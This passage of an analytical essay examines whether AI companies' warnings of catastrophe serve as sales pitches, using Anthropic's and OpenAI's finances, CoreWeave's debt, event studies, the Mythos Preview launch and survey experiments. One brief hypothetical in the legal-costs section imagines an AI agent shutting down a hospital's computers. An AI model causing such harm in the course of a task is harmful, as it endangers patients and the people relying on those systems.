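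Customers seem to be using the cheaper models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI was processing for its business customers at the end of March. They say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over it, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic's coding agents successful. Siegler noticed that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon, which are both large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, had begun to say publicly that they didn't mind if others led at the frontier. The executives wanted to send each customer's request to whichever model could handle it at a reasonable price.

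## Are AI companies financially overextended?

Losing customers to cheaper models hurts a company most if it has already promised to spend the money it expected those customers to pay. Some people who call AI a bubble mean that the companies have made too many such promises. Others mean that the shares cost too much, or that the whole industry is building more data centres than will pay for themselves.

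Any of these could be true without the others. Investors who pay three times what a company is worth will probably lose money, but the company can still pay its bills. A company with modestly priced shares can fail because a loan comes due when it is short of cash. A building boom can ruin its investors and still leave something useful behind. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions comparisons with the American railways of the Gilded Age, which kept carrying freight after many of their early investors had lost their money.

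The relief version of the financial explanation can be true only if the companies are having trouble paying their bills, or at least expect to, while the sales-pitch version requires only that somebody wants to raise a share price.

### What Anthropic earns and loses

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, so outsiders know more about its finances than about OpenAI's. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast for three months.

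Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which was small relative to its revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main reasons given in the company's filing. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than renting it years ahead. It also recorded a $2 billion expense for matching employees' donations to charity, although it paid no cash for this.

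Excluding the cost of donations and of shares given to staff, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. This overstates its profit a little, because shares are a real form of pay.

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss without paying anyone.

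Such a loss grows when investors value the company more highly, so it is poor evidence that the company is going under. It does matter to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller share of a valuable company. Accounting adjustments of this kind made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

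By the blogger Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. He concluded that "Anthropic has spent very little money."

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the computing needed to serve its customers. Doctorow's claim that AI companies lose money on each new customer is therefore wrong about Anthropic, at least for computing costs. But the company spent another $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Doctorow's other complaint, that the companies can never stop rebuilding, fits these figures much better.

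### Nearly $900 billion of promises

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, but the contracts run until 2045. According to EconoTimes, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion, including that $69.8 billion, is due by the end of 2030.

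The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualised revenue. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised about $79 billion, before fees, when it went public in November. The total, about $226 billion, is more than three times what it owes in the first year.

Whether it can pay until 2030 depends on its sales. Suppose its revenue never grows again. From October 2026 to the end of 2030 it would take in

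4.25 × $68 billion = $289 billion.

With the $226 billion it already has, that makes $515 billion, enough to pay the $447.5 billion and leave $67 billion for salaries and everything else. Its non-computing costs were running at about $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so it would just about manage, but it would then face as much again after 2030 with little cash left. If its revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, it would be $77 billion short before paying any salaries.

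This arithmetic is rough because it ignores interest and repayment on the credit line and leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under computing contracts with no fixed price. But it suggests that slower growth alone would not cause Anthropic to fail before 2030. The company would also have to lose a large part of its existing business or sign many more computing contracts.

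Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed to spend whether or not anyone uses its models, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its own commitments.

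So far the customers have stayed and increased their spending. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The risk is that competition from cheaper models could reduce what those customers pay, even if none of them leave. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million.

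The contracts also create a problem for the relief version, because some of them require payment for capacity even if Anthropic leaves it idle. About $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, but the other $682 billion looks firm. Anthropic would still owe that money if it slowed its research. It could sign fewer new contracts and use the spare chips to serve more customers, but it could not get out of its existing contracts by citing safety.

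Anthropic's total commitments also include deals signed after 30 September, when Amodei had already called for a slowdown. The amount promised to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the filing a week apart. A company looking for an excuse to spend less would probably stop making new commitments first.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and that an operating loss is not the same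 as cash spent.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When cloud companies sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf, Anthropic counts everything they charge as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its sales through cloud companies. This makes Anthropic's lead in revenue look larger than it is, but it doesn't inflate its lead in profit, because Anthropic also has to record the cloud companies' share as a cost.

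Differences in how AI companies count revenue can cause a lot of confusion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, and that people took this as an admission that its business was weaker than its leaders claimed. Axios later reported that the figures differed because the higher one counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does.

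OpenAI covers its losses with investors' money. According to *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026), it was in early talks in October to raise at least $30 billion, which was supposed to last until it went public in 2027. At the third quarter's rate, $30 billion would cover about eight months of adjusted losses. The leaked forecast that alarmed Howell showed OpenAI running out of cash in 2028 unless it raised more.

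OpenAI is not necessarily about to fail. Investors were still willing to value it at $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But if investors stopped funding them, Anthropic could pay its bills for years and OpenAI probably could not, so OpenAI fits the definition of financial overextension much better.

Google is a separate case because Alphabet's advertising business pays for its AI. If Gemini lost money for a decade, Alphabet's shareholders would be unhappy, but the company would not need to find new investors every year. Google is exposed to the other companies' finances through its cloud business. It will receive the full $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to its cloud business only if Anthropic can pay, and Amazon and Microsoft also expect large sums from Anthropic.

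### What a $1.75 trillion price assumes

Anthropic sold 980 million shares in November at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion for the same closing price. The two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, and the larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

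A valuation of $1.75 trillion is about 26 times Anthropic's annualised revenue. To see what that requires, suppose that investors want the company eventually to earn a yearly profit worth 5% of what they paid:

0.05 × $1.75 trillion = $87.5 billion.

If it keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, it needs

$87.5 billion / 0.25 = $350 billion

of revenue a year, about five times what it has now. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

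| Profit as a share of revenue | Revenue needed for a 5% return | Revenue needed for an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $583 billion | $933 billion |
| 25% | $350 billion | $560 billion |
| 40% | $219 billion | $350 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% would put it in the top row, which looks very demanding. But most of its costs are for research. If it could spend a smaller share of its revenue on the next model, it might reach the bottom row without raising its prices. A slower race would therefore be worth a lot to shareholders in the long run, though it would do little to reduce Anthropic's commitments under contracts it has already signed.

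The table also leaves out the return investors want while they wait. An investor who wants 10% a year and gets no dividends needs the company to be worth $2.82 trillion after five years. If its profit margin is 25% and its annual profits are 5% of that value, it would need about $564 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's sales would have to grow by 53% a year for five years to reach that. They grew nearly that much in the third quarter alone, so the price is not absurd, but Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

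Investors have not settled on an answer. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 in the last full week of November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They closed at $119.68 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). On the larger share count, the company's value rose from about $1.3 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in less than two weeks. Its prospects can hardly have improved that much in that time, so at least one of the two prices was probably badly wrong. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, considers such a short and volatile period the wrong basis for judging the offering.

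A high share price also makes it easier for a company to fund its spending. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling 5% of itself. If investors are overpaying for Anthropic, the company is less likely to run out of money while they continue to do so. In October, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Anthropic take advantage of this by asking for a valuation of only $1 trillion and raising $200 billion to $250 billion at once, so that it could survive a few bad years. Anthropic chose to raise less money at a higher valuation.

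### Circular deals

Some of the money invested in the AI boom returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, and the AI company has a lot of chips and a famous backer. This may impress investors, but no outside customer has bought anything. The chip maker has swapped chips for a stake in the AI company, which is a good trade only if the AI company finds customers later.

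Amazon sells Anthropic computing power and has helped finance the company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists $8 billion of convertible notes that Amazon bought between 2023 and 2025, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon is therefore offering to lend Anthropic money it needs for that capacity.

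One test of such a deal is whether the AI company could pay its supplier without the supplier's help. Anthropic could in the first half of 2026, when its customers paid it $16.3 billion and it spent $12.1 billion on computing. Circular money probably mattered more in earlier years, when Anthropic's operating losses were larger than its revenue. It would still matter for OpenAI if its suppliers invested in it, because OpenAI spends about twice what its customers pay.

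Circular deals also make a downturn worse. If Anthropic got into trouble and cut its spending, Amazon would lose a customer just as its investment in that customer lost value.

Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company created for the purpose would borrow the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Holders of the safest notes would be repaid first, and the chip designer Broadcom would cover some of their losses if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

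The new company would owe the debt, so it need not appear among Anthropic's own debts, which Ortutay puts at $6.2 billion. That makes Anthropic look less indebted than it is in practice. But Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments already include leases, so adding the chip debt or Howell's $71 billion to that total would probably count many of the same payments twice.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power, shows how this kind of borrowing can go wrong even if AI is doing well. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave, which makes their deal circular. In *AI泡沫破了吗？*, 鲍 reports on an October 2026 podcast in which four investors discussed a sharp fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds.

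CoreWeave's founder, Michael Intrator, calls his method "the box":

1. A large customer such as Microsoft signs a contract, typically for five years and at a fixed price.
2. CoreWeave sets up a separate company, the box, which holds the contract, the chips and the agreement for data centre space.
3. The box borrows against all of this.
4. The customer pays the box, which pays for the data centre, the electricity, the interest and the loan. CoreWeave gets what is left.

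No box is responsible for another's debts. Intrator says a box recovers its costs in two and a half years, halfway through the contract.

The weakness, as Palihapitiya explained it, is that the income is fixed and the cost of borrowing isn't. CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and needed another $35 billion to fulfil the contracts it had signed. It was paying about 8.5% on average, but some of its debt had begun to trade at yields of about 15%. On $35 billion, the difference comes to

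(0.15 − 0.085) × $35 billion = $2.3 billion a year,

which CoreWeave cannot pass on to its customers. Palihapitiya's team thought it was only about $5 billion from breaking even. Three customers also provided 75% of its revenue.

He got his most alarming number from credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 9.53% of the insured sum each year. Investors usually assume that lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, so the price implies a yearly chance of default of

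9.53% / 0.6 = 16%,

or about 55% over five years. Palihapitiya compared it to tossing a coin.

That overstates the danger, because sellers of insurance charge more than they expect to lose, as payment for taking the risk. If lenders lost 80% in a default instead of 60%, the same price would imply a 12% yearly chance of default. The podcast also cited a betting market that gave CoreWeave a 23% chance of declaring bankruptcy by the end of 2028. Palihapitiya himself did not think the company was in real danger as long as lenders didn't panic.

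David Sacks, who in September had dared the AI companies to slow down on their own, replied that he couldn't see how CoreWeave would lose while its payback period was so short. The arithmetic mostly supports him. A box that borrows $10 billion and earns $4 billion a year after running costs has a payback period of two and a half years before interest. It would clear its debt in the third year at 8.5% interest and in the fourth at 15%, in both cases before the contract ends.

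If the box earns only $2.5 billion a year, its payback period is four years. At 8.5% interest it still owes about $0.2 billion when the contract ends, but at 15% it owes $3.3 billion and needs a new customer for five-year-old chips. High interest rates are dangerous mainly for boxes that earn less than Intrator says his do. Lenders who ask for 15% may doubt his figure, or may doubt that the customers will pay for all five years.

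### Will the building boom pay?

In Bank of America's regular survey of professional fund managers, 54% said in October 2025 that AI shares were in a bubble. A month later, for the first time in 20 years, more of them said that companies were investing too much than too little, by a margin of 20 percentage points. These are opinions about share prices and overall investment, and they don't show whether a particular company can pay its debts. They also predate the biggest rise in AI revenue, including a twelvefold increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

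The best-known calculation about the boom as a whole comes from *AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started with Nvidia's sales of data centre chips, which were heading for $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips make up about half the cost of running an AI data centre. He then doubled it again because the companies that rent the computing power also need to make a profit, and he assumed that they keep half their revenue after paying for it. AI therefore had to bring in $600 billion to justify one year of chip purchases, far more than it was bringing in.

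Cahn's figure of $600 billion in annual revenue is too high as a test of a single year's spending, because a year's chips don't have to pay for themselves within a year. If they last five years, they need to bring in $120 billion a year. But if companies buy the same amount every year, each year's chips add another $120 billion to the annual revenue they need, which reaches $600 billion after five years. Cahn's figure is therefore about right if the boom continues.

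The same method gives a higher revenue requirement for 2026. Scherer puts the large technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure that year at $650 billion. This already includes the buildings, so the method doubles it only once, to $1.3 trillion in required revenue, or $260 billion a year for five years. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $108 billion. Other companies also earn money from AI, and some of it, such as revenue from better-targeted advertising, is hard to identify in their accounts. But AI revenue would have to grow a lot to cover 2026's spending alone, and the companies are still building.

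The usual reply is that nobody can get enough computing power. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, said on the podcast that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told him that supply would not return to normal before the end of 2028. Horowitz also said that chips were staying useful for six to eight years instead of three to five, which would reduce the yearly revenue needed to pay for them.

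In 1999, Ben Horowitz's company Loudcloud had to sign three-year contracts for internet bandwidth at $15 a megabit. By 2001, a glut had cut the price to 50 cents, and anyone who had borrowed to buy at the old price was ruined. Horowitz thinks AI is different because the dot-com companies had too few customers, while AI companies have more than they can serve. Even so, he won't invest in companies like CoreWeave because their whole business frightens him.

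The shortage is good evidence that the data centres built so far are in use, but weaker evidence that they will be profitable, because customers create only part of the demand. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research and future models. That demand lasts as long as investors and executives believe the next model will be worth the money, and a company can cut its research much faster than a builder can cancel a data centre.

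A slowdown would reduce this part of the demand. If the leading companies trained fewer models, they would need fewer chips unless their customers' use grew enough to make up the difference, and the shortage that reassures CoreWeave's lenders could end early. A slowdown might eventually make OpenAI and Anthropic more profitable, but the people who lent money to build their data centres would have good reason to fear it.

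## Do warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies money?

In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, the linguist Emily Bender summed up the view that the warnings are a sales pitch: "doomerism is another kind of AI hype". If the hype works on investors and customers, AI companies should bring in more money after the warnings.

AI companies raised far more money as talk of extinction spread, but this proves little about whether the warnings attracted it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to build more AI then made people worry. Measuring the warnings' effect would require separating it from the effects of everything else that was happening, and financial economists have a standard way of trying to do this.

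### Event studies

An event study compares a share's return after an announcement with the return expected from the wider market. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. The chief executive gives a frightening speech, and the shares rise 4% on a day when the market rises 2%. They would probably have risen 3% anyway, so the abnormal return is

4% − 1.5 × 2% = 1%.

If the shares often differ from their expected return by 2% in a day, an extra 1% could easily be chance. Researchers therefore average many similar announcements. With 25 speeches, the typical error in the average is 2% / √25 = 0.4%, so an average abnormal return of 1% would be hard to attribute to chance.

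*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes how researchers use this method to study security breaches, and what it requires. The company must have publicly traded shares, the announcement must have a public date, and no other important news can come out at the same time. The result measures only what investors expect, which may be wrong, but that is enough here because a sales pitch works if investors believe it.

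Nobody appears to have published a good event study of AI companies' warnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies model releases instead, comparing companies whose shares tend to do well when AI use grows quickly with those whose shares tend to do badly. In the five trading days after 29 releases by leading developers, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other influences on returns. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant. The effect of 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

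So investors do seem to respond to news of more capable AI, as they would have to if warnings worked as a sales pitch. But the companies that benefited, which included the travel firm Expedia, were not AI developers. Investors can also try a newly released product, whereas they mostly have to take the developer's word for a warning.

Shen (2026) came closer to studying fear in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, which used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 to measure how each company's shares moved with different kinds of risk news. Only news classed as misinformation was reliably connected with returns. The shares that responded best to it earned about half a percent a month more than those that responded worst. Even that may have little to do with misinformation, because the biggest peaks in this category of news were mostly about AI laws and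 safety commitments. Shen could build usable measures for four of seven kinds of risk, and those four did not include failures of AI safety.

Bonds offer a hint about whether investors expect a catastrophe. People who expect either extinction or limitless wealth have less reason to save, so both beliefs should raise long-term interest rates. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that rates on American government bonds fell around the releases of leading models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added more open-weight models, for a total of 47. Rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the two roughly cancelled out. Björkegren stresses that the data are sparse and the pattern could have other causes, but the results give no sign that new models from OpenAI or Anthropic led bond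 investors to expect extinction.

### The Monday after Amodei's essay

Amodei published his call for pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026, and AI shares fell around the world when markets reopened on Monday. The closing figures below come from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), and the morning figures come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

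| Share or index | Change on 14 September | Connection with the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% at the close | The wider American market |
| Nvidia | −3.4% at the close | Sells them chips |
| SoftBank | −10.7% in Tokyo | Major investor in OpenAI |
| SpaceX | −2% at the close | Gets part of its business from AI |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% in the morning | Owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic |
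| Microsoft | +1.6% in the morning | Investor in OpenAI |
| Amazon | −1.6% in the morning | Investor in OpenAI and Anthropic |

If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market (an invented figure), they should have fallen 1% that day, so their abnormal return was −2.4%. For a company worth $5 trillion, that would be a loss of more than $100 billion. But this loss is weak evidence of how the warning affected Anthropic. A slowdown would reduce chip sales, so the same warning could lower Nvidia's value and raise Anthropic's.

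The investors in AI companies are poor substitutes too. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their sales could keep growing while their spending fell. That might explain why Alphabet's and Microsoft's shares rose, whatever happened to the value of their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. SoftBank depends much more on OpenAI, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public until 2027, which delayed SoftBank's chance to profit from a listing. SoftBank's shares could have fallen because of the slowdown, the delay or both.

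There was plenty of other bad news that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) mentions rising oil prices after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, high bond yields and traders' estimate of an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell another 0.5%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) blamed interest rates. Evidently, the index could fall that much without a new warning about AI.

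Amodei had said that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, which might attract investors, but he had also asked everyone to slow down, which might put them off. Monday's prices can't show how much each statement affected investors.

Frightening predictions about jobs had a larger effect earlier in the year. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble*, a Reuters column, describes a 20% fall in American software services shares in less than a month, amid viral posts about mass unemployment. One post, by the head of the AI company Otherside AI, got 85 million views. An optimistic reply to the pessimists got 1.1 million views and had little visible effect on share prices.

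This is better evidence for the sales-pitch version, since investors who sell software shares because they expect AI to replace software may well want to own AI companies. But the columnist inferred the cause from the timing. The posts also predicted unemployment and a stock market crash, which investors can picture much more easily than extinction.

### Companies without a daily price

The obvious shares to study would be those of the companies giving the warnings, but OpenAI's don't trade on an exchange, and Anthropic's didn't until 19 November. A private company's value usually becomes known only when it raises money, perhaps every six months. If its valuation doubles between two rounds, and the company has meanwhile published three warnings, released two models and tripled its sales, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the warnings.

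By July 2026 people could at least bet on the two companies through cryptocurrency exchanges, using perpetual futures. These are contracts with no expiry date whose price follows something else, in this case the expected price of a company's shares. *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test* (Basar, 2026) describes them as a round-the-clock indication of demand before a listing. In the week Anthropic went public, their prices implied that the company was worth about $1.7 trillion, close to its value after the first day of trading.

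Prelisting contracts had been a less accurate guide in June. According to 金融界's *AI抛售潮压不住市场热情！Anthropic(ANT.US)永续合约押注“上市即涨”，隐含估值约达1.7万亿美元* (2026), contracts on SpaceX traded at about $176 on the morning of its listing, and the shares opened at $150. The market in Anthropic contracts is also so small that a few enthusiasts could move the price. The open positions reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) total about 0.025% of Anthropic's implied value.

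Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, used the contracts to measure traders' response to Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts fell 1.8% and OpenAI's 5.0% between 15 and 17 July, while shares in Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, fell 35.1%. Taboga did not adjust these figures for the wider market, and warns that the same days brought company earnings and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Still, traders don't seem to have seen a strong free rival as a disaster for Anthropic.

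Someone could do the same for Amodei's essay. If the contracts traded all weekend, their prices in the hours after 10 a.m. on Saturday would be the most direct evidence available of whether his warning made Anthropic look more valuable. That evidence would still come from only one announcement in a thin market.

### Mythos Preview

The best example of the sales-pitch version is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws and would not be made generally available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to 12 launch partners, including itself, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and about 150 more joined in June.

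A company trying to sell expensive software to the world's largest businesses could hardly have planned a better launch than Anthropic's. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Officials' warnings also gave the model publicity that advertising can't buy. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about it, and the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

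Holding back a model can also be good business. Thompson pointed out in Stratechery that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers. Offering Mythos only to companies that could pay a lot could avoid making the shortage worse. It would also make the model harder for rivals to copy, which would help Anthropic keep its prices high. Thompson had called Anthropic's approach "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and compared it to the boy who cried wolf, though he added that the wolf does come in that story.

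Anthropic's warning about Mythos's hacking ability had a factual basis. Mosk cites Britain's AISI, which found that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. In 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos completed every step of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, although the network had no active defenders. On an American government test of whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

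Mosk then looked at how companies used Mythos. The large companies that had it more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude, and took no longer to fix them. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the companies and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. But it would be very odd for companies to find so many real flaws with Mythos if its ability were imaginary. This counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerated, though it doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

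Holding Mythos back may have cost money because people who would have paid for it couldn't buy it. About 7,200 outside researchers and teams received credit for finding software flaws in 2024, and many of them earn a reward for each flaw, so they would have been natural customers. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had specialised in the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved on to other companies' software. Many other businesses would presumably have paid for the model too.

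How much Anthropic lost depends on whether it had chips to spare. Suppose it could have used 100,000 chips to serve Mythos for 1,500 hours, or about two months, and each would have earned $4 an hour. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, keeping the model back cost

100,000 × 1,500 × $4 = $600 million.

But if they were busy serving older Claude models at $3 an hour, Anthropic gave up only the extra dollar an hour, or $150 million in total. Thompson's account of the shortage suggests that this second figure is closer. Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled that quarter, so holding the model back can't have hurt it very badly.

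Björkegren recounts that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and then kept the weights of GPT-3 secret. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began around the time the models became worth money.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because the researcher decides who reads it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity. Others read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

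The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it rose by 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about AI.

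The experiments showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, and participants in every group worried more about those harms than about extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

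The rise in perceived capability is the result most relevant to the sales-pitch version. People who read that AI might destroy humanity come to think it can do more damage, but a company selling office software needs them to think it would be more useful in their work. The participants also had no money at stake.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might influence which research gets funded and what regulators spend their time on, even if individual readers keep worrying about present harms. A company that faced fewer rules about bias or privacy as a result would save money even if its sales didn't rise.

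Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on willingness to invest, though it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could give several hundred fund managers the accounts of an invented AI company and ask what they would pay for its shares. A third would see only the accounts, a third would also see a warning of catastrophe, and a third would see the warning and a request for a slowdown. Comparing their answers would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the request, which Amodei combined.

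### What the warnings cost

A company that acts on its warnings loses customers. Anthropic doesn't let companies controlled from China or Russia use any of its models, and in September 2025 it extended the rule to their majority-owned subsidiaries anywhere in the world. That excludes large potential customers such as Huawei and Lenovo. The rule may also make Claude harder to copy, which would offset some of the loss. Mosk adds that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk hacking in their public models and sell less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. Anthropic could have given the same warnings without turning these customers away.

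Warnings also attract investigators, since a company that has described its product as a threat to humanity can expect awkward questions about why it sells it. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether the two companies had broken consumer protection law. Axios later reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic expected it might face significant costs and have to change how it designs its models. The commission had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so it might have investigated even if nobody had published a warning.

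The same statements could be expensive in court. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would want to show that the agent's maker knew this could happen, and an essay by its chief executive would help them. Suppose the essay raised the chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit from 20% to 30%. The expected cost would be

(0.30 − 0.20) × $10 billion = $1 billion.

Staying silent is also legally risky, because shareholders can sue a company that hid a danger it knew about. But the warning in Anthropic's prospectus should protect it from such lawsuits even if its chief executive published no essays.

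## Do the warnings follow a shrinking lead, a shortage of money or dangerous incidents?

Company heads' warnings of catastrophe should come after a rival's advance if they are meant to protect a lead, after a shortage of money if they are meant to raise funds, and after a frightening event if they come from fear. The table compares eight occasions between 2019 and 2026. On two of them, both in 2025, a company had a commercial reason to shift attention to catastrophe but mostly didn't.

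| Occasion | What people said | Was the lead shrinking? | Was the speaker raising money? | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI withheld its full model for fear of misuse | No | Yes, Microsoft invested that July | GPT-2's surprisingly fluent writing |
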